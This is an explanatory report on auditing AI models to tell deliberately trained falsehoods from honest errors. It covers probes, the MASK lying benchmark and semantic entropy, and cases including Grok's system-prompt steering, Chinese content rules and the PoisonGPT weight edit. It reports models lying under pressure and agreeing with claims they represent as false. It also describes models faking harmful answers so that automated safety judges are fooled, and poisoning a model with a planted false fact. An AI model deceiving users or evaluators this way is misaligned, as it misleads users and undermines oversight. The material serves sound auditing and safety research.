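# Telling trained-in falsehoods from honest errors when auditing AI models

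## Why a model gives a false answer, and what each cause predicts

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions. When the model gives a false answer, it usually lacks the right information or has learned wrong information. But the training that makes a model polite can also make it deny an event or misstate a figure, and a reader sees the same false sentence either way. An auditor, meaning someone outside the company who examines the model, therefore has to work out whether the model holds the true answer and whether the developer meant it to give a false one.

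An honest error is a false answer that a model gives because it lacks the knowledge, or because it learned something false that nobody meant to teach it. A trained falsehood is a false answer that the developer deliberately trained the model to give.

In an invented case, the Velmora dam failed in 1994 and killed 340 people. A user asks a model for the death toll, and the model answers 12. The firm that built the dam owns a large stake in the model's developer. The stake gives the developer a motive to train the model to understate the toll, but it is not evidence about how the model came to answer 12.

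### How a model comes to hold a fact

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes text while a training program adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. The resulting base model mostly just continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

A base model picks up facts slowly, as a by-product of learning to predict text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model, and found that the probability of the correct words rose a little at each exposure and fell again until the next one. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether the model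 can recall it, and that this holds within each language. A model might well give the Velmora toll correctly in the language of the valley and get it wrong in English, even if no one trained it to give a false answer.

How often a fact appears in the training data only loosely predicts whether a model knows it. Between one checkpoint and the next, the models in *LMEnt* (2025) forgot about 5% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned about 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model knows a fact just because the fact is well known.

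Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The model learns to imitate sample dialogues, and then to favour the better of two candidate answers. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what this does to the facts already in the weights. They ran a true statement through a model ("The city of Paris is in France") and then a false one about Seattle. They copied activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, from the true run into the false run, one place at a time. Where this pushed the model's verdict from false towards true, the activations held some information about the fact. The maps of these places for the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven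 sets of statements.

Du and colleagues also built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from activations. The direction that separated true statements from false ones was much the same before and after post-training, while the direction that governed refusals had changed. If this is typical, a developer who trains a model to answer 12 may well leave the 340 in place for an auditor to find. However, Du and colleagues studied very plain statements and ordinary post-training, in which nobody was trying to hide a fact.

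### Six routes to the same sentence

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the information and produce something plausible. It may have the evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. The model's statement is the same in all three cases, and Shi and colleagues conclude that its cause is whichever explanation the surrounding evidence best supports. An auditor also has to consider a fourth possibility, that the developer trained the model to give the false answer.

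**A knowledge gap.** The model never learned the toll and guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, with the request to answer only if it knew. Three attempts brought three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and shows that a model which cannot sort well must also generate errors:

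err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the base model's output that is false, and err_sort is the model's error rate when its probabilities are used to sort an even mix of valid statements and errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a calibration term that is small after pretraining. If a birthday is absent from the training text, the model can only guess which dates are valid, so err_sort is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. The lower bound on err is therefore close to 1, and almost any date the model produces for that person will be wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, as birthdays do not, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get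 at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. Recent models still show the trade-off between guessing and abstaining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without web search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) finds no statistical reason why pretraining must lead a model to invent facts of the kind that appear more than once in the training data. A wrong death toll for a widely reported disaster therefore needs some further explanation, though it may be an innocent one.

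**A copied falsehood.** In 1994 the construction firm issued a press release saying 12 people had died, and newspapers everywhere reprinted it. Several years later the official inquiry found that 340 had died, but few people cited the document. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains that lopsided data can make a false continuation more probable than the true one, particularly where the true fact is rare or its wording varies. A model that answers 12 has accurately learned what its sources say, and its answer is still an honest error.

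**Suppressed knowledge.** The inquiry's figure of 340 appeared in the training text often enough that the base model gives it when asked. The developer then fine-tunes the model on several hundred dialogues in which the assistant answers 12. The true figure is still in the weights, but the model no longer states it. This is a form of topic-specific steering, which changes a model's answers on chosen subjects and leaves its other answers unchanged.

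**An implanted belief.** Here the developer trains the model on thousands of machine-written news reports, memoirs and engineering papers, all written as if 12 were the correct figure. This technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning. If the training works, the model treats 12 as true and uses it when a user asks it to rank dam disasters or calculate compensation per victim. Suppressed knowledge and implanted beliefs are the two forms of trained falsehood.

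**An instruction or filter at run time.** The model would answer correctly on its own, but something outside its weights changes the answer. This may be a system prompt (instructions that an operator places before the user's message) or a filter. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers that can end a conversation or pass it to a less capable model. Those classifiers are meant to prevent misuse, not to falsify history, but the same mechanism could intercept questions about a dam. An auditor using a chat window may therefore not be getting replies from the model under audit.

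**A lie that the developer never sought.** A model rewarded for agreeing with people may tell the construction firm's press officer that 12 people died while its activations mark that figure as false. Any statement that a model makes while representing it as false is a knowing falsehood, whatever caused it. Anthropic reports that when system prompts pushed Mythos 5.1 towards conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, its written reasoning identified the claims as false but it went along anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm". Causes on this list can therefore combine, since the operator's instruction prompted the falsehood and a disposition left by training allowed it.

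A model's answers can contradict what it represents internally even without a reward for agreement. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the fine-tuning data. Answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but became inverted on chat messages. Because correct labels and an innocent purpose produced this mismatch, an auditor should be slow to infer from a similar one that the developer intended the false answers.

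### Accuracy, honesty and intention

The standard vocabulary for part of this topic comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth. It lies when it states something that differs from its belief, intending someone to accept the statement as true. Honesty therefore depends on how the model's statements relate to its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

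To apply these definitions, Ren and colleagues ask the model a question in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement. They separately ask the same question neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers conflict, they record no belief and don't count the answer given under pressure as a lie. Another model reduces each reply to a definite claim so that a program can compare the claims. The automated results matched hand labels in 86.4% of a validation sample.

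Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). In early 2025, leading models lied in 27% to 63% of the scenarios. The best models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard have since reached honesty scores of about 96%, but evasive replies and cases without a clear belief also count as honest, and these make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses. Scores still vary widely among open-weight models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for comparable models.

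In the dam example, the model lied under MASK's procedure if it writes 12 in a press statement but answers 340 when someone simply asks. If it answers 12 every time, to neutral and indirect questions alike, the procedure treats 12 as its belief and classes it as inaccurate but honest. That verdict is right for a copied falsehood but badly wrong for suppressed knowledge, because a developer who trains a model to answer 12 to every question, however neutral, also changes the answers used to measure its belief. MASK therefore catches lies that depend on the situation, but classes a falsehood trained in thoroughly enough as an honest mistake. How far any method can verify what a model believes is a separate and hard question.

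The developer's intention is a separate matter. Ren and colleagues write an intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not try to measure one, and that intent belongs to the speaker, not to the company. Two developers could run the same training program on the same documents, including ten thousand reprints of the 1994 press release. One bought a newspaper archive in bulk without reading it, while the other picked the archive because it wanted the model to answer 12. The resulting models are identical, so neither questioning them nor reading their activations can distinguish the two companies. That requires evidence about people, such as who chose the data, what they wrote to each other, and what they asked contractors to produce.

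### What the auditor can try, and what to expect

The available tests depend on the auditor's access, which comes at three main levels. With queries only, an auditor can repeat a question, reword it or switch languages, but is always testing the whole product, including its run-time layers. With downloadable weights, the auditor can run the model without the developer's system prompt or filters, train probes and fine-tune. The auditor can also consult the base model if the developer published it. Laubrock had base and post-trained versions of six models, but checkpoints from every stage of post-training for only two. Access inside the company can add the run-time rules, the training data, the staff, and intermediate versions such as the "snapshots" that Anthropic takes during training. The company decides how much of this an outsider sees, unless the law requires disclosure.

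The table gives each cause's predictions for the Velmora question. "Fine-tune" means light training on candid answers to unrelated questions. This is a form of elicitation, meaning any prompting or training intended to bring out knowledge that a model does not normally show. The last row marks the causes that the test cannot separate because they predict the same result.

| Cause | Ask again | Reword neutrally | Change language | Probe | Fine-tune | Base model |
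|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Figures vary | Figures vary | May improve | No figure stands out as true | Figures vary | Figures vary |
| Copied falsehood | 12 | 12 | May change to 340 | 12 reads as true | 12 | 12 |
| Suppressed knowledge | 12 | 340 may slip out | May change to 340 | 340 reads as true | 340 | 340 |
| Implanted belief | 12 | 12 | May change to 340 | 12 reads as true | 12 | 340, unless implanted in pretraining |
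| Run-time instruction or filter | 12, or a blocked reply | 340 may slip out | May change to 340 | 340 reads as true | 340, even before fine-tuning | 340 |
| Unsought lie | 12 while the pressure lasts | 340 once the pressure is gone | 12 if the pressure carries over | 340 reads as true | 340 | 340 |
| **Same prediction** | All except a knowledge gap | Copied and implanted; suppressed, run-time and often unsought | All except an unsought lie | Copied and implanted; suppressed, run-time and unsought | Copied and implanted; suppressed and unsought | Suppressed, run-time, unsought and usually implanted |

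The table's predictions are tendencies, and some are less reliable than others. Some honest errors persist when the question is repeated, so asking again is not a clean test for guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. Changing the language is the weakest test in the table, because an innocent difference in coverage and a filter that matches only English words can both change the answer.

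The probe column depends on how good the probe is, which three measures describe. Suppose an auditor runs a detector over 1,000 false answers, 20 of them trained falsehoods, and it flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. The false-positive rate is the share of those other answers that are wrongly flagged, here 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly in each group, here 80% and 95%, which gives 0.875, compared with 0.5 for chance. Even with that score, three quarters of the flagged answers are not trained falsehoods. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random trained falsehood above a random false answer from the other group, and chance is again 0.5.

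Probes have trouble with the lies that post-training encourages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements on sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user against what it represents as true. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the larger chat model and 0.59 in the smaller. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that the truth direction survives post-training. Most likely, the direction survives for plain statements about cities and numbers but shifts where the model has learned to please users.

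A base model's answers can also be misleading. Laubrock also tested statements with and without a negation. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones with accuracy at or near the ceiling in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected the problem. A base model that answers 12 may therefore still represent 340 internally as the correct answer, so an auditor who has its weights should probe it as well as question it.

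Two pairs of causes in the table are the hardest to tell apart. A copied falsehood and an implanted belief look alike in every column except the base model's, and a change of language can flip the answer in either case. If the developer mixed its documents into the pretraining text, they look alike in the base model's column too. Suppressed knowledge and an unsought lie differ only in how they respond to rewording or translation, and even that difference disappears if the lie has become a habit that needs no pressure. In each pair, one cause is the developer's doing and the other is not. An auditor who found 340 in the base model, 340 in the probe and 12 in every reply could say with some confidence that post-training changed the Velmora answer. The auditor would need the fine-tuning data and the instructions of whoever ordered the fine-tuning to say that anyone wanted the answer changed.

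## Documented cases of steered answers and how the cause was found

When outsiders have learned for certain why a chatbot gave slanted or false answers, the proof has usually been a document or an admission. In many of these cases, the cause was a system prompt rather than training. The fullest record concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X.

### Grok in 2025

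In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and asked to see the reasoning behind its answer. Grok reported an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Models can invent instructions, so this alone would have been weak evidence, but xAI let users see Grok's system prompt, and they found the line there. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin said that Musk had played no part.

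The steering therefore certainly came from the system prompt, and one person certainly wrote the line there to keep certain sources out of the answers. We have only Babuschkin's word that nobody senior approved it. When Nolan asked Grok about Musk, it replied that he "amplifies disinformation", so nobody had trained the model itself to avoid that answer.

Three months later, Grok began bringing South African politics into unrelated conversations. One user asked whether reports of a baseball pitcher's pay were accurate and got a paragraph about "white genocide", a claim that Grok called "highly debated". The same reply mentioned that South African courts had rejected the claim, so the model still had the contrary evidence. xAI announced that someone had changed the prompt on 14 May without authorisation. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific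 response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this person bypassed xAI's review process, and Neowin notes that the company didn't identify them.

Even before the announcement, Grok's reply to the baseball question suggested that the system prompt was the cause. A system prompt precedes every question, whatever the subject, while a model trained on slanted articles about South Africa would be unlikely to bring up the country when asked about a pitcher's salary. This was only a clue, because clumsy fine-tuning can also affect answers on other subjects. Somebody plainly wanted Grok to give a particular answer, but xAI did not disclose who or why.

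That May, Grok's answers changed in two other ways that were never explained as clearly. Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May prompt change was responsible. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that when the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok whether climate change was an urgent threat, it cited the findings of American government scientists and then set climate sceptics' arguments against them. Dessler said earlier versions had not done this.

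When a reporter asked Grok about the climate answers, it replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which "could amplify minority views". xAI did not comment. Grok's explanation may be right, but a chatbot can also produce such an explanation from press coverage of Musk's complaints about it. Another possible cause is that Grok draws on posts from X, many of which deny climate change. In that case, Grok would have copied false arguments that nobody at xAI chose. Without a document or an admission, the cause remains uncertain.

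### Finding the responsible lines

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could see the next change. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, the company added instructions. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Another told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in several posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

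xAI ran ablations, which means removing or changing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them produces the behaviour. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it blamed three lines worded differently from the obvious suspect, the line about political incorrectness. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to go along with whatever earlier posts in a thread had started, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

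An ablation is better evidence than reading the prompt, since a suspicious line may have no effect while a harmless-looking one causes the harm. Few readers would have suspected the line telling Grok to be engaging. However, xAI was investigating its own product and gave no figures for how often each version of the prompt produced such posts. Musk also attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". That is a trait of the model, and it fits xAI's account, because a less compliant model might have refused to praise Hitler even with the same three lines in its prompt. xAI's staff chose the prompt's wording, but the company called the results undesired, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone there wanted those posts.

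Working from outside xAI, New York Times reporters isolated the effect of Grok's system prompt on its answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes their method. They took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its programming interface under each of the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. Because only the prompt changed, any consistent shift in the answers must have come from it, provided that xAI served the same model each time.

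One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics", but under the 6 July prompt it replied that data and analysis linked the left with more violent incidents. Between those dates, a user complained about Grok's statement that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Several studies support that statement, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

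By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times's summary quoted by FlowingData (2025), so the prompt evidently shifted opinions imprecisely. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the slant came from the prompt, though the comparison wouldn't reveal anything that xAI had trained into both versions.

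The instructions came from xAI itself, not a rogue employee, and Musk had said publicly what he wanted changed. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates. This establishes an intention to steer the answers but not an intention to deceive, since Musk presented the changes as corrections of media bias, and most of the questions asked for opinions, which can be slanted without being false.

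Retrieval, the step in which a chatbot looks up material before it answers, produced another case that July. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views* describes Grok 4 answering a question about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched Musk's posts on the subject, noting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", before it answered "Israel". Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". The search record shows where the answer came from, but not whether anyone at xAI had told Grok to consult Musk's views. Grok might have developed the habit without being told to, if it knew that Musk owned it.

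### Why prompts dominate the record

Steering is easiest to catch when it comes from a system prompt. System prompts are written in readable sentences, users can often extract them, and their effects appear overnight and vanish when the company deletes a line. Trained-in falsehoods are harder to trace because training leaves no such text behind and usually comes with a new model that differs from the old one in many other ways. The public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often developers train falsehoods into models.

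The closest thing to a training case in Grok's history began in June 2025, when Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" and said he would use them to train Grok. The replies that Czopek lists include claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. The request is evidence of a plan to shape the model's views through its training data, but not of which replies xAI used.

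If Grok had learned the claim about smoke from these replies, its answer would be a trained falsehood only if xAI's staff had picked the claim knowing it was false. Examining the model could not show whether they had, as in the case of the two developers who bought the same newspaper archive.

### What China's content rules prove

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), issued in 2023, give developers that serve the public in mainland China a general legal duty to shape their models' answers. Article 4 obliges providers and users of these services to uphold core socialist values. It forbids false and harmful information, as well as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to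 the public in mainland China.

A national standard turns these duties into procedures. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 kinds of risk in training data and generated content, beginning with violations of core socialist values. Its measures reach every layer of a chatbot:

- Before collecting data from a source, the developer must check a sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
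- During training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's answers as a main measure of quality. The standard suggests fine-tuning on specially labelled examples and retesting with a bank of risky questions.
- Once the service is running, the developer must screen what users type with keywords, classifiers or other means.

The testing rules give developers the strongest reason to change the model's weights. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, measured on the model's own output before any other processing, so an output filter alone isn't enough. Training the model to refuse all sensitive questions wouldn't work either, because the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a second set, which has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer therefore needs a model that answers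 most questions about Chinese history without harming the national image.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both the 2025 standard and a 2024 forerunner. In its introduction to the forerunner, CSET describes the guidelines on Chinese politics and history as specific to the country's tightly censored internet. It also says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 version, given the competition among Chinese developers.

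These texts show that the state wants certain answers shaped, but like the dam builder's stake in the Velmora example, they give every developer subject to them only a motive. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so they can hardly claim not to have known what it required. But neither text requires a developer to state any particular falsehood. The standard even requires measures to reduce errors, although it defines accuracy as agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and on a political subject the mainstream view may be the official one.

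The rules also don't specify a method. One company might fine-tune its model to give the official version of an event. Another might remove every source that mentions the event from its training data, leaving its model to guess or repeat whatever remained. The second model would have a real knowledge gap, so probing it for the suppressed truth would find nothing. An auditor who took that result as proof of an innocent mistake would be wrong, because the company created the gap on purpose.

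Testing Chinese models' answers can narrow the possibilities, but the developer's internal records would narrow them further. Under the standard, assessors look at training records, the rules given to data labelers, and the results of the refusal tests. A developer that complies should therefore have documents showing what it taught its model about sensitive subjects, though an outside auditor may have no right to see them.

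### A false fact edited into the weights

In a well-known 2023 demonstration, *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin deliberately put a falsehood into the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They changed its answer to a single question, so that when asked who first set foot on the moon, it named Yuri Gagarin.

Huynh and Hardouin used a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which makes a small change to one block of the model's weights so that the internal pattern for a chosen subject leads to a new fact. They supplied the subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and the new answer, and the program calculated the change. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page included a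 warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the planted falsehood.

The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin take this as a sign that standard tests would miss such an edit. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because ToxiGen concerns hateful language and there is no reason to expect a mistake about astronauts to affect the score. A quiz on space history could have exposed the change at once. Their broader point still holds, since a tester would have to guess which of countless facts somebody had altered.

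The cause is known here because the two authors published their code and explained their purpose. If they hadn't, a user who noticed the Gagarin answer could have put the same question to the original GPT-J-6B and found that the copy answered differently, but that would not have shown who made the change or why. They argue that publishing a model's data and code would not fully establish its origin either, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to train the same weights twice.

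### Wrong answers that nobody is known to have ordered

Models can also give false answers in a consistent pattern that no one is known to have chosen. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied what models do when a user asks for something dangerous. Some appear to help instead of refusing, but their harmful-sounding instructions contain subtle errors that make them useless.

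According to a secondhand summary of the study on Papernotes, the researchers put harmful requests to more than 80 models. The system prompt told each model that it had to sacrifice honesty by faking an answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by complying. The model reasoned in a scratchpad, named its choice and then replied. Many leading models chose to fake an answer. Grok 3 rarely did, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. Because the prompt described faking as an option and gave an example, the results show which option models prefer, not how often they fake answers in ordinary use.

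Panfilov and colleagues could not find out why some models preferred to fake harmful answers. Neither the type of post-training, the use of explicit reasoning, nor a general tendency to lie explained the preference. More capable models were not clearly more willing to fake (the correlation across 41 models was 0.21, which could easily be chance), but their fakes were more convincing. When the researchers told models to fake, the answers fooled every automated judge they tried, meaning every program used to read a reply and decide whether it is truly harmful. An auditor who reads only the replies faces the same difficulty.

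Probes did better when the researchers trained them on activations recorded while a model processed the same facts under honest and dishonest instructions. According to Papernotes, in three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged between 99.6% and 100% of the faked answers and between 0.5% and 4.8% of replies to everyday requests. This comparison favors the probes, because the two groups differ in subject as well as in honesty, and the everyday replies were not honest mistakes about dangerous topics.

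A second test came closer to an auditor's problem. The researchers rewrote mathematics problems around either a harmful or a harmless theme, keeping the calculation the same. A model that solves the harmless version but fails the harmful one can do the mathematics, so its error is unlikely to come from a lack of ability. The probes did less well on this test, with an average F1 score of only 0.49. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are faked with the share of faked answers that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. The probes scored above 0.75 in large models but failed in small ones.

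The researchers also tested whether the direction they had found with the probe affects behaviour. Without intervention, about 52% of answers to the harmful problems were new errors of this kind. Pushing the model's activations one way along the direction raised the share to 96%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 5%. The direction therefore helps to produce the false answers rather than merely correlating with them.

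These lies are most likely an unintended side effect of training models to be both helpful and harmless, but a developer could have reasons to want them. In one experiment, researchers wrote a system prompt that told a model to fake its answers, then attacked the model with a program that searches for wording to break its safeguards. The program settled on wording that seemed to work, but the probe classified 96% of the resulting answers as fake. A company might well choose to mislead attackers in this way. Reading the system prompt would expose an instruction given at run time, as it did with Grok in February 2025. If a developer had trained the habit in on purpose, an auditor would need the developer's training records to find out.

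## Comparing answers across wordings, languages and developers

An auditor who has neither the model's weights nor the developer's records can still repeat the question that produced a false answer, reword it, translate it, put it to other companies' models, or change one detail, such as the name of a country. Each comparison weakens some explanations of the false answer but not others.

### Repeating the question

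A language model picks its words partly at random, so a model that is guessing at the Velmora death toll tends to give different plausible figures when asked repeatedly, while one trained to answer 12 tends to give 12 each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this difference into a measurement. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another attempt might well produce a different one. Their method has three steps:

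1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning, using a second model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. "Twelve people died" and "The death toll was 12" each follow from the other, so they go into the same group.
3. Compute the entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, p(g) is the share of answers that fall into group g, and the entropy is

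H = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g)

Suppose four out of ten answers give the toll as 12, three as 40, two as 150 and one as 7. The entropy is then 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85 bits. If all ten answers mean 12, the entropy is zero, even if each is worded differently. Without the grouping step, those ten answers would score 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, and a stable answer would look like guessing. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual words.

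High entropy is fairly good evidence of a knowledge gap, and so of an honest error, but low entropy is much weaker evidence of a trained-in falsehood, because widespread misconceptions also produce consistent answers. A model trained on many texts claiming that people use only a tenth of their brains may repeat the claim in every sample, with an entropy near zero.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied these stable mistakes, which it calls self-consistent errors. As models grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more so, and therefore made up a growing share of errors. All four types of detection method that the paper tested had serious trouble with self-consistent errors.

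The same paper found that self-consistent errors often differ from one model to another, and used this to improve detection by adding evidence from a second model's internal activity. But if models that weren't trained to state falsehoods make different stable errors, an auditor can't conclude much from the fact that only one company's model answers 12.

Rare answers are also worth checking. If nine answers out of ten are 12 and one is 340, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, and an automatic test would probably classify the model as confident. But a model that had not been trained on the inquiry's figure would be unlikely to produce it by chance, so the single 340 suggests that the true figure is stored in the weights. It doesn't show why the other nine answers were 12, because training text that contained both figures, but the press release's far more often, could produce the same split.

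### Changing the wording

Rewording a question tests whether the false answer depends on particular words. A model trained to give a scripted answer may repeat it almost word for word, even where it doesn't fit the question.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes such scripts in R1-0528, an update to DeepSeek's R1. The original R1 often explored sensitive questions at length, but the update more often gave a "template response", a shorter set of points that evaded the question and usually read like statements from Party representatives.

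Scripts are easiest to recognise when they don't fit the question. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, put the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. Asked how Australia views the current international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to China "under the leadership of the Communist Party". Phrases such as "win-win cooperation" and "community with a shared future for mankind" recurred across models and countries. The subject of the question does little to explain such an answer, as was also the case when Grok wrote a paragraph about South Africa in reply to a question about baseball.

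Official phrases alone are weaker evidence, because a model can pick them up from its training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media when given the first ten words. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their models to learn these phrases. An auditor should give more weight to a slogan in an answer about Australia than to the same slogan in one about Chinese foreign policy.

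### The same questions for Chinese and American models

China's content rules give its developers a motive to steer political answers, so researchers have compared Chinese models with others. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). The subjects came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages it had blocked. Pan and Xu generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

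When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Refusals were most common for questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and rare for questions about China's leaders and policies.

The accuracy results bear more directly on trained falsehoods than the refusal results do, because a refusal isn't a false answer. Pan and Xu called a response completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key components of the correct answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Pan and Xu left Llama out because it sometimes replied in English. In their regression, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were significantly more inaccurate than GPT-3.5, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, both at about 8%, were not.

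BaiChuan's figure probably makes it look more accurate than it is, since a model that refuses most questions has few chances to answer wrongly. If the figure is a share of all responses, as seems likely, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give and about a third of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. The automatic scoring agreed with human judgments of accuracy only 83% of the time.

The inaccurate answers took three forms, and they suggest different causes:

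- **Refutation.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that there was no official information identifying him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. This reads like a script, and the model shows no sign of guessing.
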